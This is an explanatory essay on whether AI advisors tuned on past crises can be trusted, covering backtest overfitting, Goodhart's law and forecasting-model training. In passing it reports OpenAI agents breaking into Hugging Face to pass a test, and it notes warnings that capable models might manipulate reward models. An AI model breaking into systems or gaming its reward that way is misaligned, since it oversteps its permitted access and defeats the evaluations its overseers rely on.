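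Only one of the sixty factors, a large rise in the stock market before the crisis, had a robust link to the crisis's severity. Rises in house prices and the quality of financial regulation did not. The evidence for trade and investment deficits and for low reserves was weaker. If all sixty factors had been irrelevant, about three would still have passed the usual 5% test by luck, so even the stock market result calls for some caution.

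Rose and Spiegel acknowledge that they ignored links between countries. If the crisis spread from the United States through banks and trade, a country's exposure to American losses may have mattered more than its own policies. A better measure of that exposure might have predicted the damage more accurately, but a forecaster in 2006 would have had to know to use it. Rose and Spiegel also wrote in early 2009, before the full damage was visible.

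Machine learning has improved some of these predictions. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) summarizes research in which methods that combine many decision trees predicted trouble in individual banks better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Those methods can be trained on data from thousands of banks, but there have been far fewer national crises. The dataset in *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) covers 33 countries over 30 years and contains 69 banking crises, many of which belonged to the same international wave.

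*Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) compares machine learning with logistic regression on three stock market crashes, and no method was best on all three. Before the dot-com crash, a random forest (a method that combines decision trees) caught 95% of the cases it should have flagged, but its AUROC was only 0.29, which is worse than guessing. Its other scores imply that about 61% of the cases in that test called for a warning, so a system that always raised the alarm would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 58% for the forest.

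### Banks that did badly twice

*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examined whether banks that suffered in the 1998 crisis learned from it, and found much stronger continuity between crises. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, and frightened investors sold risky assets of every kind. Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, lost 44% of its capital in a month, and the Federal Reserve arranged for other firms to rescue it.

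"This Time Is the Same", a 2012 paper by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, compares the fall in 347 American banks' share prices in late 1998 with their returns from July 2007 to December 2008. For every percentage point a bank lost in 1998, it lost about 0.66 percentage points a year more in the later crisis. A 1998 loss one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) larger than average also raised a bank's chance of failure by about 5 percentage points, when the average chance was 7.5%.

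The head of Lehman Brothers said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98." Lehman went bankrupt six months later. Fahlenbrach and colleagues mention banks whose executives credited the 1998 crisis with real improvements, such as Goldman Sachs, which arranged to borrow for longer periods. But across the whole sample, the banks that had done badly in 1998 did badly again, whether or not they had kept the same chief executive.

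The banks that did badly in both the 1998 Russian crisis and the 2007–2008 financial crisis had more debt for each dollar of shareholders' money, relied more on short-term borrowing, and had grown faster in the three years before. A bank that has to renew its borrowing every few days is in trouble whenever lenders become frightened, whether by Russian bonds or American mortgages.

The link between banks' performance in 1998 and in 2007–08 came mostly from the worst performers. The fifth of banks that did worst in 1998 had returns about 23 percentage points a year lower in 2007–08 than the fifth that did best, while the middle three fifths did not differ reliably from the best. The link appeared only among the larger half of the banks.

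The study is better evidence of lasting weakness than of lasting skill. One serious weakness can ruin a bank in many different crises, but a good result may only mean that the crisis did not expose the bank's weakness, or that the bank had lent little to the borrowers who failed. The study also includes only banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006, so it can't show what happened to those that disappeared in between. And the fragile banks may not have been making a mistake, since Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that shareholders may have gained more from the risks in good years than they expected to lose in bad ones.

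The prime minister's staff should therefore give more weight to a bad record than to a good one. If an advisor repeatedly assumed that rivals were bluffing, and was badly wrong about several of the thirty crises, the staff would have good reason to expect the same error over the ultimatum. If the advisor avoided that error, they could rule out that weakness, but not any that the thirty crises couldn't expose.

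The two crises were also only nine years apart, and both involved sudden losses on assets that investors had thought safe, followed by forced sales. The study therefore shows continuity only between similar crises from the same era.

### What officials remembered about the Depression

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, was a leading scholar of the Great Depression, the closest precedent, and had studied it for most of his career. He accepted the argument of Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz that the Federal Reserve had made the Depression far worse by letting banks fail and the money supply collapse. At a party for Friedman's ninetieth birthday in 2002, he promised that "we won't do it again."

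In *Hall of Mirrors* (2015), the economic historian Barry Eichengreen argues that lessons from the Great Depression prevented a much worse outcome in the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and lent heavily to banks at home and to central banks abroad. Governments increased spending and mostly avoided trade wars like those of the 1930s. American unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in 1933.

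Eichengreen also argues that officials learned from the same history to look in the wrong place. In the 1930s, depositors at ordinary banks panicked, and deposit insurance later made such panics rare. By 2008, much lending had moved to investment banks, money market funds and other firms outside the insured banking system. Officials underestimated the damage that the bankruptcy of Lehman, an investment bank without ordinary depositors, would cause. The day after Lehman went bankrupt, a money market fund that had lent to it could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors began pulling their money out of similar funds. Calm among depositors was no longer a good sign that the financial system was safe.

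Once officials saw where the panic was in 2008, an old remedy worked. Within days the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, much as the government had insured bank deposits in the 1930s.

Eichengreen argues that because officials had avoided a second Depression, they felt less pressure to reform finance as thoroughly as their predecessors had in the 1930s, and governments withdrew support too early. Many turned to cutting deficits in 2010, while unemployment was still high.

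This is one historian's reading of one crisis, and we can't know how officials who had never studied the Depression would have handled 2008. Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Paulson have also maintained that they had no legal power to rescue Lehman. If they are right, their reading of history explains less of that decision, though it would still help explain why they were less prepared for a panic outside the ordinary banks.

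### Why some lessons carried over

The lessons that carried over were about what causes a financial failure or what repairs it. Lenders who can withdraw their money overnight tend to do so when they are frightened, and a central bank or treasury can calm them by promising to cover the losses. Those claims held in 1933, 1998 and 2008, although the lenders and the assets were different each time.

Lessons that depended on specific amounts or places did much worse. OFHEO's default rates, the thresholds for currency crises and the habit of watching ordinary banks all reflected the conditions of a particular period. Simpler claims based on broader data worked better in later crises. The most successful currency model used 25 years of data from many countries, while the model that fitted one episode most closely was among the worst on the next.

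People also change their behaviour in response to a lesson, which can make it obsolete. Berg and Pattillo warn that an early-warning system might stop working once governments and investors respond to it. Similarly, after new financial rules were introduced in the 1930s, much of the risk grew in firms the rules did not cover. An AI developer or rival government that knew which warning signs an advisor had learned to look for could avoid producing them.

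New data can correct an outdated number if the change is gradual and its early effects are visible, as they were in mortgage defaults. The prime minister can't count on this, because her first evidence that rivals now respond differently to threats may be this rival's response to her.

She can still ask the advisor why it expects each recommendation to work. The reason behind "Give the rival a way to retreat without humiliation" would probably still apply after AI arrives, as long as people make the rival's decisions. "Rivals who set a four-day deadline usually extend it" is only a pattern, and it could fail without warning.

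However, people often think they understand why a pattern holds when they have only observed it. Before 2007, many investors believed that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once because housing markets depend on local jobs and incomes. This explanation was plausible and decades of regional slumps seemed to confirm it, but it failed when easy credit pushed up prices in many regions together. An advisor can give an equally plausible explanation for a pattern that is about to end.

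## What happens when advisors are tuned to historical cases

The prime minister's staff tested a finished advisor on thirty crises, but its developer would probably have run similar tests many times before the staff saw it. Developers have to choose between versions with different instructions, training data or underlying models, and past crises are the obvious way to compare them. When a version does badly on Suez, the engineers find out why and change something. They may also train the model directly on answers that graders liked. If governments keep asking how the advisor would have handled Cuba, the company also has a commercial reason to raise its score on Cuba.

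Each of these steps adds Goodhart pressure, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people choose or train systems to score well on it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. This can happen without any cheating by the developer. If an engineer fixes a weakness in the advisor's handling of Suez, the score on the thirty crises rises, but the advice on the ultimatum improves only if the weakness was general.

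### Four ways a score can mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. Here the measure is the score on past crises, and the goal is good advice in future ones.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest score also favors lucky errors. A version of an advisor might score well on the Berlin crisis of 1961 because a grader had just read a book arguing for the course the advisor recommended. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, since no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest form to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the best one.

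Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it usually does. Suppose graders reward advice that lowers the estimated chance of war. This works well for ranking ordinary advisors, who range from reckless to sensible. But the highest possible score may go to an advisor that concedes every demand, which makes war very unlikely this month but also makes it very likely that another demand will follow next month. The graders would have had no reason to notice this flaw until an advisor behaved that way.

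The harm from tuning advisors to historical cases depends on how large the errors in their scores can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a normal distribution, raising the score is at worst mostly wasted effort. If very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. Backtests of crises may have such errors, because graders could give full marks to a plan that would have started a war.

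Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal it is meant to track. People who know a lot about the Cuban missile crisis tend to be good judges of other crises, partly because an interest in strategy led them to read about it. A developer could give its model every memoir and transcript of the crisis and greatly raise its score on that case, with little effect on its judgement.

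In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the measure for their own purposes. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. If a government promised to buy whichever advisor scored best, developers would find out who sat on the panel of historians and what those historians had written. The model can also be the adversary, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to pass a test.

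### Choosing the best of twenty versions

An example shows how large the regressional effect can be. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an advisor, each right half the time. On 30 cases, a version's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best version's expected score is therefore about 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.091 = 0.67, or 20 crises out of 30. The developer can truthfully report that score, but should expect the version to be right only about half the time in the next 30 crises.

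The same thing happens with better versions. If each is right 60% of the time, as the leader was in the earlier example, the best of twenty scores about 77% on average. Roughly three in ten developers would have a version that reached 80%. So the staff's 20-point lead over the leader could come entirely from picking the best of twenty advisors that were no better than she was.

Versions of the same model will not be independent, because they share most of their training and make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.77 in Spiro's forecasting test. At that level, the best of twenty versions that are no better than a coin toss scores about 58%, instead of the 67% it would score if they were independent.

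That makes the winner's score less inflated, but it doesn't remove the luck that all twenty versions share. If the thirty crises happen to suit this family of models, every version scores well, and comparing the versions won't reveal why. At a correlation of 0.77, this shared luck typically raises or lowers all twenty scores by about 8 points.

Choosing the best-scoring version can also find real skill. Suppose the versions' true accuracies average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of twenty then scores about 69%, but its true accuracy is about 54.5%. The developer has improved the advisor, but by less than a quarter of the apparent gain.

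| Twenty versions on 30 cases | Average score of the best | Its true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all right 50% of the time | 67% | 50% |
| Correlated at 0.77, all right 50% of the time | 58% | 50% |
| Independent, all right 60% of the time | 77% | 60% |
| Independent, true accuracy varies around 50% | 69% | 54.5% |

The usual remedy is a held-out set, which is a group of cases the developer doesn't use when choosing a version. The developer might pick the best version on 20 crises and then test it once on the other 10. If twenty versions all guessed by coin toss, the winner would score about 71% on the first set, because fewer cases mean more noise, and about 50% on average on the second. The second score is unbiased but imprecise, because with only ten cases, a version that is right half the time still has a 17% chance of getting at least 7 right.

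A held-out set becomes a weaker test each time the developer reuses it, because its cases then help determine which version is chosen. Suppose the winner disappoints on the held-out cases, so the developer makes twenty new versions, picks the best and tries it on the same ten cases. If each attempt has a 17% chance of scoring at least 7, the chance that at least one does is 61% after five attempts and 85% after ten.

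Developers can easily replace an overused test set when new cases arrive every day, but there are few famous crises. They also know how those crises ended, and that knowledge shapes what they consider a sensible answer. A similar effect may have helped the model of political instability, which was most accurate in the years its designers used to test it.

### How strategies tuned to past markets did later

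Finance provides the best evidence of what tuning does, because many people tune trading strategies to past prices and then see how the strategies perform. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examines 888 trading algorithms that users wrote and backtested on the website Quantopian, each with at least six months of later results.

*In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, by LeCompte, compares backtests covering 2010 to 2015 with the strategies' results from June 2015 to February 2016. The backtests were almost useless as predictions, since no single measure from them explained more than about 2% of the variation in later results. Strategies with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have slightly lower returns afterwards.

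Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a designer had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtested and later performance. This is consistent with tuning causing the gap but doesn't prove it, since designers with weak ideas may have needed more attempts, and eight months is a short time to judge a strategy.

Professionals had similar trouble. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted to clients. The median strategy's performance fell by 73% between backtest and live trading. These banks had money and reputations at stake, as would a company selling advisors to governments.

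*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to produce an excellent backtest, and adds that analysts rarely report how many they made. Bailey, Ger and colleagues note in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can easily try millions of variations of a strategy. The prime minister's staff should therefore ask the developer how many versions it tested on past crises before it chose this one. The record would be much more valuable if the developer had tested three versions than if it had tested five hundred.

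Financial markets may be a harsh comparison, however. Competition removes most easy profits, so trading strategies probably differ little in true quality, and their backtest scores mostly reflect noise. Advisors may differ much more in how well they handle a crisis, in which case their backtest scores would reflect more real skill.

### What happens when opponents know the method

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics that published research had linked to higher share returns. They compared the profits from trading on each characteristic during the years the original research covered, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication.

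The strategies' profits were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data. McLean and Pontiff treat this drop as the most that tuning to past data could explain. After publication, profits were 58% lower than in the original data, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 points to investors who had learned of the strategies. When Fortune (2012) reported an earlier version of the work, McLean explained that investors read the papers and traded on them, which moved prices until the strategies earned less.

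The decline was larger for the characteristics that had looked most profitable. Profits also fell less in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where copying a strategy costs more.

Rival governments could respond to an advisor's published record in the same way. Suppose 40 of every 100 threats of a certain kind are real. Giving way to any threat does the prime minister 1 unit of harm, defying a real threat does 4, and defying a bluff does none. Giving way to all 100 does 100 units of harm and defying them all does 160, so an advisor that recommends giving way earns a good record. Rivals who read that record learn that bluffing works and bluff more. If the 40 real threats now come with 360 bluffs, giving way every time does 400 units of harm while defying every threat still does 160, so publishing an accurate record has made the same advice wrong.

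The comparison with stock trading is an analogy, since nobody has measured how governments react to an AI advisor's record. A rival has fewer chances to learn than a stock trader, but it may care more about each one. McLean and Pontiff's finding about shares that are costly to trade suggests that advice should stay useful longer when it is hard to exploit. A rival gains little from knowing that the advisor always recommends checking evidence before making an accusation, but could gain a great deal from knowing when it recommends conceding.

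If the developer publishes the advisor's full answers, outsiders can check the scores, but rivals can also study the advice. If it publishes only the scores, governments have to take them on trust. The developer could compromise by letting an allied government's auditors read the answers in private, though more people could then leak them.

### Training models on questions that time has settled

Developers can also train a model on past events directly, instead of only using those events to choose between versions. The main method is reinforcement learning. The model makes several forecasts about an event, and the training program scores each against the outcome, then adjusts the model to produce answers like the higher-scoring ones more often. The Brier score suits this because a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates. If it estimates that an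 event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained on questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and tested on 1,265 questions asked after the last training question had been settled. With 100,000 extra training questions generated by software and seven forecasts per test question, the model's average Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the trained model was still well behind the bettors.

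One problem in that project matters for an advisor trained on crises. The researchers could show the model each question only once, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting, in which the model learned the answers instead of how to forecast. A developer with thirty famous crises would be tempted to train on them repeatedly.

The other failure was overconfidence. The standard training algorithm rescales the rewards for each question, so it penalizes a rare, disastrous forecast little more than a small error. Under that algorithm, 39% of the model's forecasts fell within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, compared with 8% without the rescaling. The model trained with rescaling gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least twenty times in an upcoming press conference with the French president. An advisor with this flaw might tell the prime minister that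 her rival was certainly bluffing.

Later work has confirmed that gains can hold on new events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*Future-as-Label*, 2026) trained a larger model on forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on forecasts from February 2025 on. Its Brier score on 293 human-written Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. The researchers fixed the training procedure in advance and did not choose between versions on held-out cases, so the selection effect cannot explain the result. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that develops this training method.

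In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence and forecast, using events from August 2025 to February 2026. They tested it on events from March to May 2026, including 230 held-out events from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system that lets a model search only the news available on a given date. Many of these questions have several possible answers, so the Brier score sums the squared errors across them and can reach 2 (lower is better). The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of correct top answers rose from 42% to 51%.

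One widely reported result does not show that gains hold on later events. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a model whose score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. But its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. A training question from autumn 2025 might mention who was in office and reveal the result of an election that the test asked about.

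None of these tests covers events long after the training period. Ye and colleagues tested on news from the three months immediately after theirs. A conflict model or banking rule can work for several years before conditions change enough to make it fail, so three months of good results provide little evidence about performance in an unprecedented crisis.

### Whether the gains reach other subjects

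The evidence on other subjects is mixed. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions, dated up to April 2025, that they had generated from news articles. They tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different news outlets, and did not look at the test results until the end. The model's Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model.

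Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting, including one of obscure facts and one of graduate-level science. This is the best evidence that training on past events can teach a habit of matching confidence to knowledge that carries over to other subjects. An advisor with that habit would be more useful in an AI crisis even if it had no special knowledge of AI.

Training only on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, did not help the model with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The team's post, *OpenForecaster*, reports that training made the model's long-range forecasts more consistent on most checks but worse on one of the simplest. The probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't should add up to 1, and by one measure the model's violations of this rule were 46% worse after training.

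Ye and colleagues also applied this training recipe to their own starting model. Its score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of questions but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on *Forecast-Dojo*, though the second change is small enough that it could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues think the recipe taught the model to judge evidence it was given but not to look for more. After the training, the model made about 8 search and reading requests per forecast instead of 12.

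Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the training questions their software selected contained the answer somewhere in the wording, even after they had told it to avoid this. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. Almost any case file on the Cuban missile crisis contains similar hints, because the people who chose the documents knew how it ended.

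The training reward also matters. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model became badly overconfident. When they rewarded only the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because a low-confidence guess earned little even if it was right. Adding the two rewards together cut that share to about 4%. An advisor trained to avoid low scores might similarly learn to recommend that a prime minister consult her allies and keep her options open, whatever the crisis.

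### What tuning on famous crises might teach

These experiments trained models to predict events. Training a model to advise on historical crises is harder, and the following discussion of its effects is conjecture.

There are far fewer famous crises than forecasting questions, and any large model's training data already includes how those crises ended. The historical record also doesn't show how well advice would have worked if nobody followed it, so the reward used in training has to come from human judgments. Since historians cannot grade a hundred thousand answers, a developer would probably train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their grades.

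In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers studied this danger by training language models against an imperfect reward model and checking the results with a better one that stood in for the truth. The better model's score rose at first, then fell as training continued to raise the imperfect one's. They also described how a reward model might learn to prefer long answers because good answers tend to be long, so that training produces longer answers that are no better. They warned that more capable models might deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs were too weak to do. Current models are much stronger, so the exact curves from 2022 are mainly of historical interest.

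If a developer did tune an advisor in this way, it might learn to favour whatever the winners did. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled that the president put the odds of the Soviets going to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If that estimate was right, the peaceful outcome owed a good deal to luck. Graders who know that the blockade worked will tend to reward it, and a model trained on their grades would learn that such risks are worth taking. Xu et al. (2026) note a related problem in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, where rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that justifies it.

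An advisor could also absorb its graders' view of history, which may change. For years after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, popular accounts credited Kennedy's firmness with resolving it. In 1989, Sorensen admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide that the settlement explicitly included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. A panel of historians in 1975 would probably have marked down an advisor that proposed such a trade, while a panel today might give it full marks.

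The advisor may even reduce the historical set to one rule. Suppose restraint was the better choice in 21 of the thirty crises and firmness in the other 9. An advisor that always recommends restraint scores 70%, the same as one that studies each situation and is right 70% of the time. If firmness is the better choice in six of every ten AI crises, the first advisor's accuracy falls to 40%. Scoring the two groups of past crises separately would reveal the problem, because that advisor would be right in all 21 restraint cases and none of the 9 firmness cases. If firmness had usually worked in the past crises, an advisor could learn to always recommend firmness, and its overall score would obscure this in the same way.

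### How tuning could build general skill

The argument for tuning is that people also learn from past cases. Officers study old battles and doctors review old patients, and few people would say this only teaches them to pass exams. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form of Goodhart's law allows for tuning to do more than raise scores. If good scores and good advice both come from careful reasoning about what a rival wants, training that improves this reasoning improves both.

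Ye and colleagues tested which skills their training had improved. They had other models forecast from the articles their model gathered before training and from those it gathered after. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not had this training, both did slightly better with the articles gathered after training, by about 0.01 on the Brier score. When the trained and untrained versions of their own model read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Training had therefore made the model's searches more useful, even to other models, and improved the conclusions it drew from the results. A model that had only memorised past questions could not have made these gains on events that happened after its training.

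A developer can estimate how much of an advisor's improvement is general by comparing its gain on the crises used for tuning with its gain on crises left out. If tuning raises the score from 50% to 80% on the first group and from 50% to 60% on the second, about a third of the improvement is general and the rest is specific to the tuning cases. The developer can also repeat the comparison during training and stop when the score on the left-out crises levels off, since any further gain on the tuning crises is probably not general.

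Another check is to change a decisive fact in a familiar case. In an altered version of the Cuban crisis, for example, the documents might show that Khrushchev had already lost control of his submarines. An advisor that still recommends the blockade for the same reasons has probably memorized the case rather than learned how to reason about a crisis.

The main difficulty is the number of cases needed. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% reliably, a developer would need about 380 crises for the version before tuning and as many for the version after it, though fewer if both advised on the same ones. The records of 475 international crises since 1918 that Douglass and colleagues used would be about enough. Most of those crises are obscure, which helps because a model is less likely to have read how they ended and graders are less likely to have firm opinions about them. But they all predate advanced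 AI, and only training on one era and testing on another can show whether the skill survives a change that large.

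## Which strategic skills carry over in people

Tuning an advisor on past crises helps in an AI crisis only if it builds skills that outlast the period they came from. The longest record of which skills last comes from people, since diplomats, generals and forecasters have often had to switch between kinds of problems. It also helps show how much of the prime minister's own skill might not carry over to a new kind of problem.

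Strategic skill has at least seven parts, which should go out of date at different speeds.

| Skill | What a past crisis can test | How far it should depend on the era |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating probabilities | Whether events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time | Little for the method, a lot for the figures it starts from |
| Modelling a rival's aims and beliefs | Whether the advisor predicted the rival's next move | Little while people decide for the rival, a lot if machines do |
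| Reasoning about bargains and commitments | Whether it found an offer that both sides could accept and keep | Little |
| Running a sound decision process | Whether it looked for missing facts and compared several options | Very little |
| Knowing how the thing at stake works | Whether it understood missiles or mortgages | Almost entirely |
| Noticing that a case is new | Whether it dropped a precedent that did not fit | Little for the habit, more for the warning signs |
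| Weighing values | Whether its trade-offs were open and consistent | Little for the priorities, more for the things to weigh |

A single grade for each crisis mixes these together. An advisor that recommends bombing the missile sites in Cuba may have put the chance of Soviet retaliation too low, misread Khrushchev, or misunderstood how quickly crews could launch the missiles. Or it may have judged the risk as Kennedy did but been more willing to accept it. Misunderstanding the launch times would matter little over the ultimatum, but the first two mistakes could be disastrous. Testers can distinguish these causes by asking the advisor for its probabilities, its prediction of the rival's reply and its reasons, and grading each one.

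### When experience leads to good judgement

Daniel Kahneman studied how professionals misjudge things, and Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who judge them well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, meaning that visible signs are reliably linked to what will happen or to which action will work. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

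Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. A burning building tends to show signs before it collapses, and a commander who misreads them finds out soon. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price.

National crises partly meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political events, like share prices, almost unpredictable. But they group warfare with poker, where luck matters and good moves still reliably improve the odds. A crisis contains both kinds of problem. Predicting a rival's reply to a message is closer to poker, while predicting whether a settlement will last ten years is closer to predicting share prices.

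Crises do much worse on the second condition. An official who faces one serious crisis every two years will see fifteen in a thirty-year career, whereas researchers have estimated that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice. The feedback is also slow and sometimes false. Until Sorensen admitted the truth about the missiles in Turkey, for example, people who learned from the public story of the Cuban crisis learned the wrong lesson.

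Feedback can reinforce a mistake. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands. A leader who mobilises because she expects an attack may likewise take the rival's response to her mobilisation as proof that she was right.

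Experience can also mislead when the same signs mean something different in a new setting. Nurses in intensive care for newborn babies learned to spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, and a few of the signs they used were the opposite of those in adults. A nurse moving there from an adult ward would have faced a concept shift, and her experience would have misled her on those signs.

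Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills and bad at spotting fraud. A diplomat negotiates hundreds of times and often learns within weeks whether an offer worked. She may therefore be skilled at wording a proposal but unskilled at judging whether a rival will go to war. An engineer who trains AI models has had enough practice to judge whether a training run can stop safely, but has had none in judging the intentions of a rival's cabinet.

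Nobody has had that practice with AI crises as a whole. Kahneman and Klein illustrate missing experience with a crew that knows fires well but has never fought one in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. Kahneman and Klein add that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, so the prime minister's strong feeling that her rival is bluffing is poor evidence that he is.

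Replacing intuition with a formula does not solve this problem. Formulas often beat people when the available clues are only weakly predictive, mainly because they apply the same rule every time. But Kahneman and Klein would use a formula only where there are many similar cases and conditions are unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete.

### How far learning travels

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether practice at one task improves performance at a very different one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), by Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala, reviews the modern evidence on training in chess, music and working memory. Playing chess makes people better at chess, but the training seemed to improve general mental ability or schoolwork only a little. That improvement mostly disappeared when researchers compared the trainees with people who had spent the time on some other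 activity.

Rules of reasoning carry over better. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested American graduate students in several subjects at the start of their training and again two years later. Students of psychology and medicine became much better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, and chemistry students did not. Psychology and medicine constantly require thinking about uncertain evidence and comparison groups, so their students had learned rules that apply almost anywhere.

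Even when people know a useful rule, they often fail to see that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave students a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one student in ten thought of it unaided. Others first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads. About three quarters of them solved the puzzle when told to use the story, but only about three in ten did without this hint.

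Comparing examples helps people see how they apply to a new problem. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) gave management students two short cases that used the same negotiating device, a contract whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. Students who compared the two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the device in a later negotiation as students who studied each case separately. This is fairly direct evidence that bargaining skill can transfer between subjects, but the students negotiated soon after the lesson, with no lives at stake.

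### Leaders who chose the wrong precedent

Leaders in a crisis have the same trouble as the students with the tumour, except that several stories come to mind and some are wrong. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined the American government's reasoning for entering the Vietnam War in 1965. Officials mostly compared Vietnam with Korea. That comparison suggested that the war was an invasion by a communist neighbour, that the United States could stop it, and that attacking the North too hard might bring China in. Khong argues that this explains why President Johnson entered the war and raised the pressure gradually, when he could have done less or much more.

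George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, preferred the comparison with France, which Vietnamese forces had defeated in 1954. He also listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea, such as the many southerners who were fighting their own government. He did not persuade his colleagues. Khong's explanation is that people choose a precedent by its surface features, then interpret new facts to fit it.

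Sceptics reply that leaders may decide first and then pick a precedent to justify it. Khong answers that officials used the same comparisons in private as in public, and that the comparison with Korea explains how they chose to fight.

Neustadt and May collected many more cases in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In one, a soldier at an American army base died in early 1976 of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford's advisers thought of 1918, and he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the government stopped the programme in December after reports of a rare paralysis among the more than 40 million people vaccinated.

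Neustadt and May recommend writing down what is known, what is unclear and what is only presumed, then listing how the precedent resembles the new case and how it differs. A prime minister considering a strike on a developer's data centre could compare it this way with Israel's 1981 bombing of the Iraqi reactor. The motive is the same, but the Iraqis could not copy a reactor, whereas a developer can copy a partly trained model to another site, so the strike might achieve much less.

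Both books are built around famous decisions, several of which went badly, so they can't show how often precedents mislead. Experiments give a rough idea. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, asked experts and novices to predict what the parties would decide in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, reports that forecasters who had to work through analogies step by step were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for those who did not. Accuracy rose to 60% among those who thought of several analogies or had direct experience of one. People avoided the method when they weren't required to use it, because it was hard work.

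Most people are poor at predicting a particular rival's choice, even in familiar kinds of crises, but they can improve with a method that anyone can learn.

### Whether experienced leaders get better results

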